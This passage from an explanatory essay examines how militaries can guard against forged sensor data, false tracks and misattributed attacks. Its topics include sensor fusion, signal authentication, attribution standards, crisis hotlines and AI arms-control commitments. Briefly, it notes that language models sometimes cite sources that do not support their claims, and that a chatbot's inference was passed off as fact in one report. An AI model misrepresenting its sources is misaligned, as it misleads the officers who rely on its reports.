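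The benefit depends on how the software combines the readings. If both sensors must agree before it raises an alarm, forgery becomes harder, but an attacker can hide a real attack by blinding one of them. If either sensor can raise the alarm alone, hiding becomes harder, but a forger has to fool only the weaker one. No setting is best against both kinds of deception, so a military has to decide which is the greater threat.

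Comparing sensors may not expose a false distance if only one of them measures distance well. In 2022, Hallyburton and colleagues tested self-driving software that combines a camera with lidar. They added false laser returns along the camera's line of sight to a real car, which made the software report a car at the wrong distance. The attack deceived only the lidar, but the camera picture did not contradict the false returns because a car really was in that direction and a single camera is poor at judging distance. A second camera some distance from the first would have given an independent estimate of distance.

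### Proving where a signal came from

Authentication adds to each message a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Europe's Galileo navigation satellites have offered this to civilian users since July 2025. Each satellite sends its message with a code, then releases the key for checking that code a little later, when a forger can no longer use the key. This stops anyone from inventing satellite messages. An attacker can still record genuine messages and rebroadcast them after a short delay, which shifts the position a receiver calculates. Authentication also does nothing against jamming.

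Ships could sign their AIS broadcasts in the same way, but the world's fleet would need new equipment and governments would have to agree on who issues the keys. Signatures would have exposed the false tracks of NATO warships in 2021, because the forger presumably would not have had the ships' keys. They would not have exposed the false positions of the spoofed ships in the Gulf, because those ships would have signed the positions their own receivers calculated.

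Technology and media companies have developed a similar standard for pictures, called C2PA. A camera signs each photograph, and editing software adds a signed record of changes. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer found a way to make it sign an image that was not authentic. A forger could also get a signature from a working camera by photographing a fake picture on a good screen. Most genuine pictures still have no signature, so a missing one proves little. Signatures are more useful when an army can insist on them. If it required its satellite-image suppliers to sign every picture when they first receive it, nobody could alter the picture on its way to the analysts without invalidating the signature.

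Written reports need a record of origin too. American intelligence agencies have required source citations in finished analysis since 2007. In an AI-written report, each claim should link to the passage that supports it, because language models sometimes cite documents that don't support their claims. An officer who followed such a link in the report on the Chinese ship would probably have seen that the nuclear components were the chatbot's own inference.

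Checking the links in an AI-written summary takes time, which the summary is supposed to save. Checking them also fails if a forger has planted the source, because the link then leads to a document that matches the summary. Tracing each document back to its first publisher would help, because an invented story on five websites would then count as one source.

### Standards for naming a culprit

Attackers do not identify themselves, so standards for attribution have to govern how analysts work. American intelligence agencies require analysts to state how likely a conclusion is and, separately, how much confidence the evidence deserves. An analyst might think that North Korea was very likely responsible for an intrusion but have low confidence because the whole case depends on one piece of code. A threat detector that gives a single score does not show likelihood and confidence separately.

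Separate teams can also expose weak evidence. In January 2017 the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump win the presidency, while the National Security Agency had only moderate confidence. The agencies published the disagreement, so readers knew that the evidence had not convinced all three equally. But separate teams will still agree if they all read the same forged report. Leaders can also ignore dissent. After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small unit to argue against the prevailing view. The unit still existed in October 2023, when Hamas's attack took Israel by surprise.

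Analysts can judge each clue by how hard it would have been for an impostor to plant. Code is easy to copy, while the Dutch service's view through the Russian hackers' own security camera would have been very hard to fake. Analysts can also test a conclusion by setting aside every clue that an outsider could have copied and checking whether the remaining evidence still supports it. This test would probably have removed North Korea as the main suspect in the Olympic attack, because most of the evidence against it was copied code.

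A forger who knows which clues investigators trust will plant ones that seem hard to fake, as Turla in effect did when it worked from Iranian servers. A strict standard of proof will also leave some guilty states unpunished, which encourages attacks, as Baliga and colleagues describe. No international rule settles how much proof is enough. Under a voluntary norm that UN members endorsed in 2015, states should consider all relevant information after a cyber incident, including the difficulty of attribution, but the norm sets no standard of evidence.

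### Responses that someone can still stop

A forged alarm does less harm if the response to it can be undone. A government can recall bombers but not missiles. Officials could call off the boarding of the Chinese ship even though aircraft were already in the air, because nobody had boarded it yet.

Reversible steps can still be dangerous. A rival that sees bombers take off may raise its own alert, and a forger who knows both sides' procedures might need to trigger only the first step. Pakistan could easily reverse its air-force alert after the hoax call, but India might have mistaken the alert for preparation to attack.

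Officers also need time to check a warning, and it is easier to set that time aside in advance than to ask for it in a crisis. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A commander could require a minimum delay between an AI alert and any use of force. The rule would need an exception for immediate self-defence, and a deceiver would try to make the false threat fit it.

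Rivals can ask each other what is happening. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It carried encrypted text instead of voices, which reduced misunderstandings and would have stopped a caller like the one in 2008. In a 1971 agreement, they promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, and this could create a risk of nuclear war. That wording covers an induced false alarm. Under a 1988 agreement, each gives at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. Such notices only help if they reach the radar crew, as the Norwegian rocket of 1995 showed.

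A hotline doesn't help if the other side won't answer, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Shared data are also more useful than reassurance, because a denial proves little. At New Year 2000, Russian and American officers watched missile-warning data together in Colorado in case the change of date caused computer faults. That June the two governments agreed to set up a permanent joint centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

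### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can check whether the other is complying. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements, such as counting neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable test exists for AI. Fujimoto and Benz see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of agreed limits. But older forms of openness are disappearing. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, on-site inspections stopped in 2020 and data exchanges in 2023. The treaty expired in February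 2026.

American law goes a little further than the statement with China. The defence act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of orders and the need for human action to carry out a president's decision. The act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to write security rules for AI that cover threats such as tampering and data poisoning. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires tests against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. This comes closest to a requirement to test for induced false alarms, but it applies to weapons, not to software that writes intelligence reports.

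The UN General Assembly passed a nonbinding resolution on military AI in December 2024. A year later it passed another, also nonbinding, that called for human control of nuclear command systems that use AI. The United States and Russia were among the few countries that voted against the second resolution.

Promises that humans will decide whether to launch a weapon do not protect the warnings those humans act on. Suppose a forger makes satellites and radars falsely report a hundred missiles, officers believe the report, and the president orders a strike. The government has kept its promise, because humans made every decision. The 2025 act mentions validating the president's orders, but not the sensor data that informs them. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy review was broader, because it promised human involvement in actions critical to both informing and carrying out the president's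 decision. Even with that involvement, a person who sees only forged data has nothing to check it against.

The school strike in Minab shows the same gap, although no deception was involved. Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*. If so, human control was not enough to correct the outdated data. The Decoder reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool not linked to the official target database.

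The US military has since tried to improve the information itself. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws partly on Bloomberg, describes dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. The system can now flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts work out whether civilians use a building. Central Command has also tightened its procedures for reviewing planned targets before a strike. But Maven still cannot correct errors in the official databases.

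The military has also added more public information to its targeting process, which gives analysts a better view of civilian life, but forgers can publish information too. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry into the strike, so outsiders cannot judge whether the changes address what went wrong. Foreign Policy In Focus objects that a system built to speed up targeting has no equally clear public requirement to slow down after grave harm to civilians. Software companies, by contrast, often stop new releases when errors pass an agreed limit.

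### When caution costs lives

The main objection to all this checking is that it can delay the response to a real attack. In May 1982, during the Falklands War, the British destroyer *Glasgow* warned of approaching Argentine jets. Officers coordinating the fleet's air defence had already dealt with several false alarms and discounted the warning. A missile hit another destroyer, *Sheffield*, and 20 people died. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark*, killing 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the jet but did not defend the ship in time. The crew of the *Vincennes* knew what had happened to the *Stark* when they shot down Flight 655 in the same waters a year later.

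Whether to wait depends on what the delay itself costs. Let p be the chance that the attack is real, c the chance that a check would expose a false alarm, W the harm of a mistaken strike, and D the extra harm from answering a real attack late. If the check never rejects a real attack, waiting is the better choice when

(1 − p)cW > pD.

In the earlier example with two sensors and a possible forger, p was 66%. If a check has an even chance of exposing a false alarm, waiting is better when a mistaken strike is at least four times as bad as the delay. If p is 99%, a mistaken strike has to be about 200 times as bad as the delay for waiting to be better.

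D includes only the harm that the delay adds, not all the harm from the attack. On the *Stark*, a delay of a minute or two could mean losing the ship, so the objection is strong for a ship's air defences. It is much weaker for a nuclear power with missile submarines safe at sea, because that country would lose little by waiting an hour and could do far more damage by mistake.

Some defensive steps needn't wait for confirmation, because they harm nobody if the alarm is false. The *Stark* could have turned, launched decoys and readied its automatic gun while its officers were working out what the jet was doing. Such steps don't help when the only effective defence is to shoot at something that may be an airliner. Avoiding a mistake then depends mostly on preparation before the emergency, through reliable identification equipment and crews who have practised with false alarms as well as real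 ones.

Delaying a response also weakens deterrence less than it might seem to, as long as attackers still expect one. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988, early suspicion fell on Iran and a Palestinian group based in Syria. Investigators took almost three years to charge two Libyans. Libya handed them over in 1999, after years of UN sanctions, and formally accepted responsibility in 2003, although some people still doubt that Libya was the culprit.
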